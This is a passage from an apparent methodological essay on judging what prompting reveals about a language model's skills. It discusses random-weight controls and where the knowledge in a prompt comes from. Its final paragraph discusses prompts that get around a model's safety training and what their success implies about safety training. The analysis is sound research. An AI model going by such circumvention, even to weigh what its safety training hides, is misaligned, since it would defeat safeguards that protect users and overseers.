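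Repeating the search on a model that cannot have the skill can still provide a useful control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that prefixes trained on a GPT-2 model with random weights did barely better than always giving the most common answer. The prefixes had therefore learned little of the task, and the much better results on the trained GPT-2 mostly reflect what that model had learned. Hsu and Lai prove that powerful prompts exist for some random networks, but ordinary training did not find one here.

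The most useful restriction is on what the prompt's author has to know, because the real disagreement is about where the solution came from. Someone who cannot do arithmetic could write "Let's think step by step", but writing a program for Qiu's transformer requires knowing an algorithm, and Hsu and Lai's prompt requires samples of the correct outputs. Knowledge that the tested model itself wrote into the prompt counts as the model's own, but labelled answers used to filter or choose prompts count as outside help.

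Applying the restriction does not always produce a yes-or-no answer. For example, when a prompt contains a clinical formula, an evaluator has to weigh what the prompt's author knew against what the model still had to do.

The same question applies to prompts that get around a model's safety training. Petrov and colleagues argued in 2023 that the success of such prompts shows that safety training only masks undesirable skills. This inference is good when the prompt's author knew nothing about the harmful task. But if the prompt contained the dangerous method, its success may show only that the model can follow instructions.
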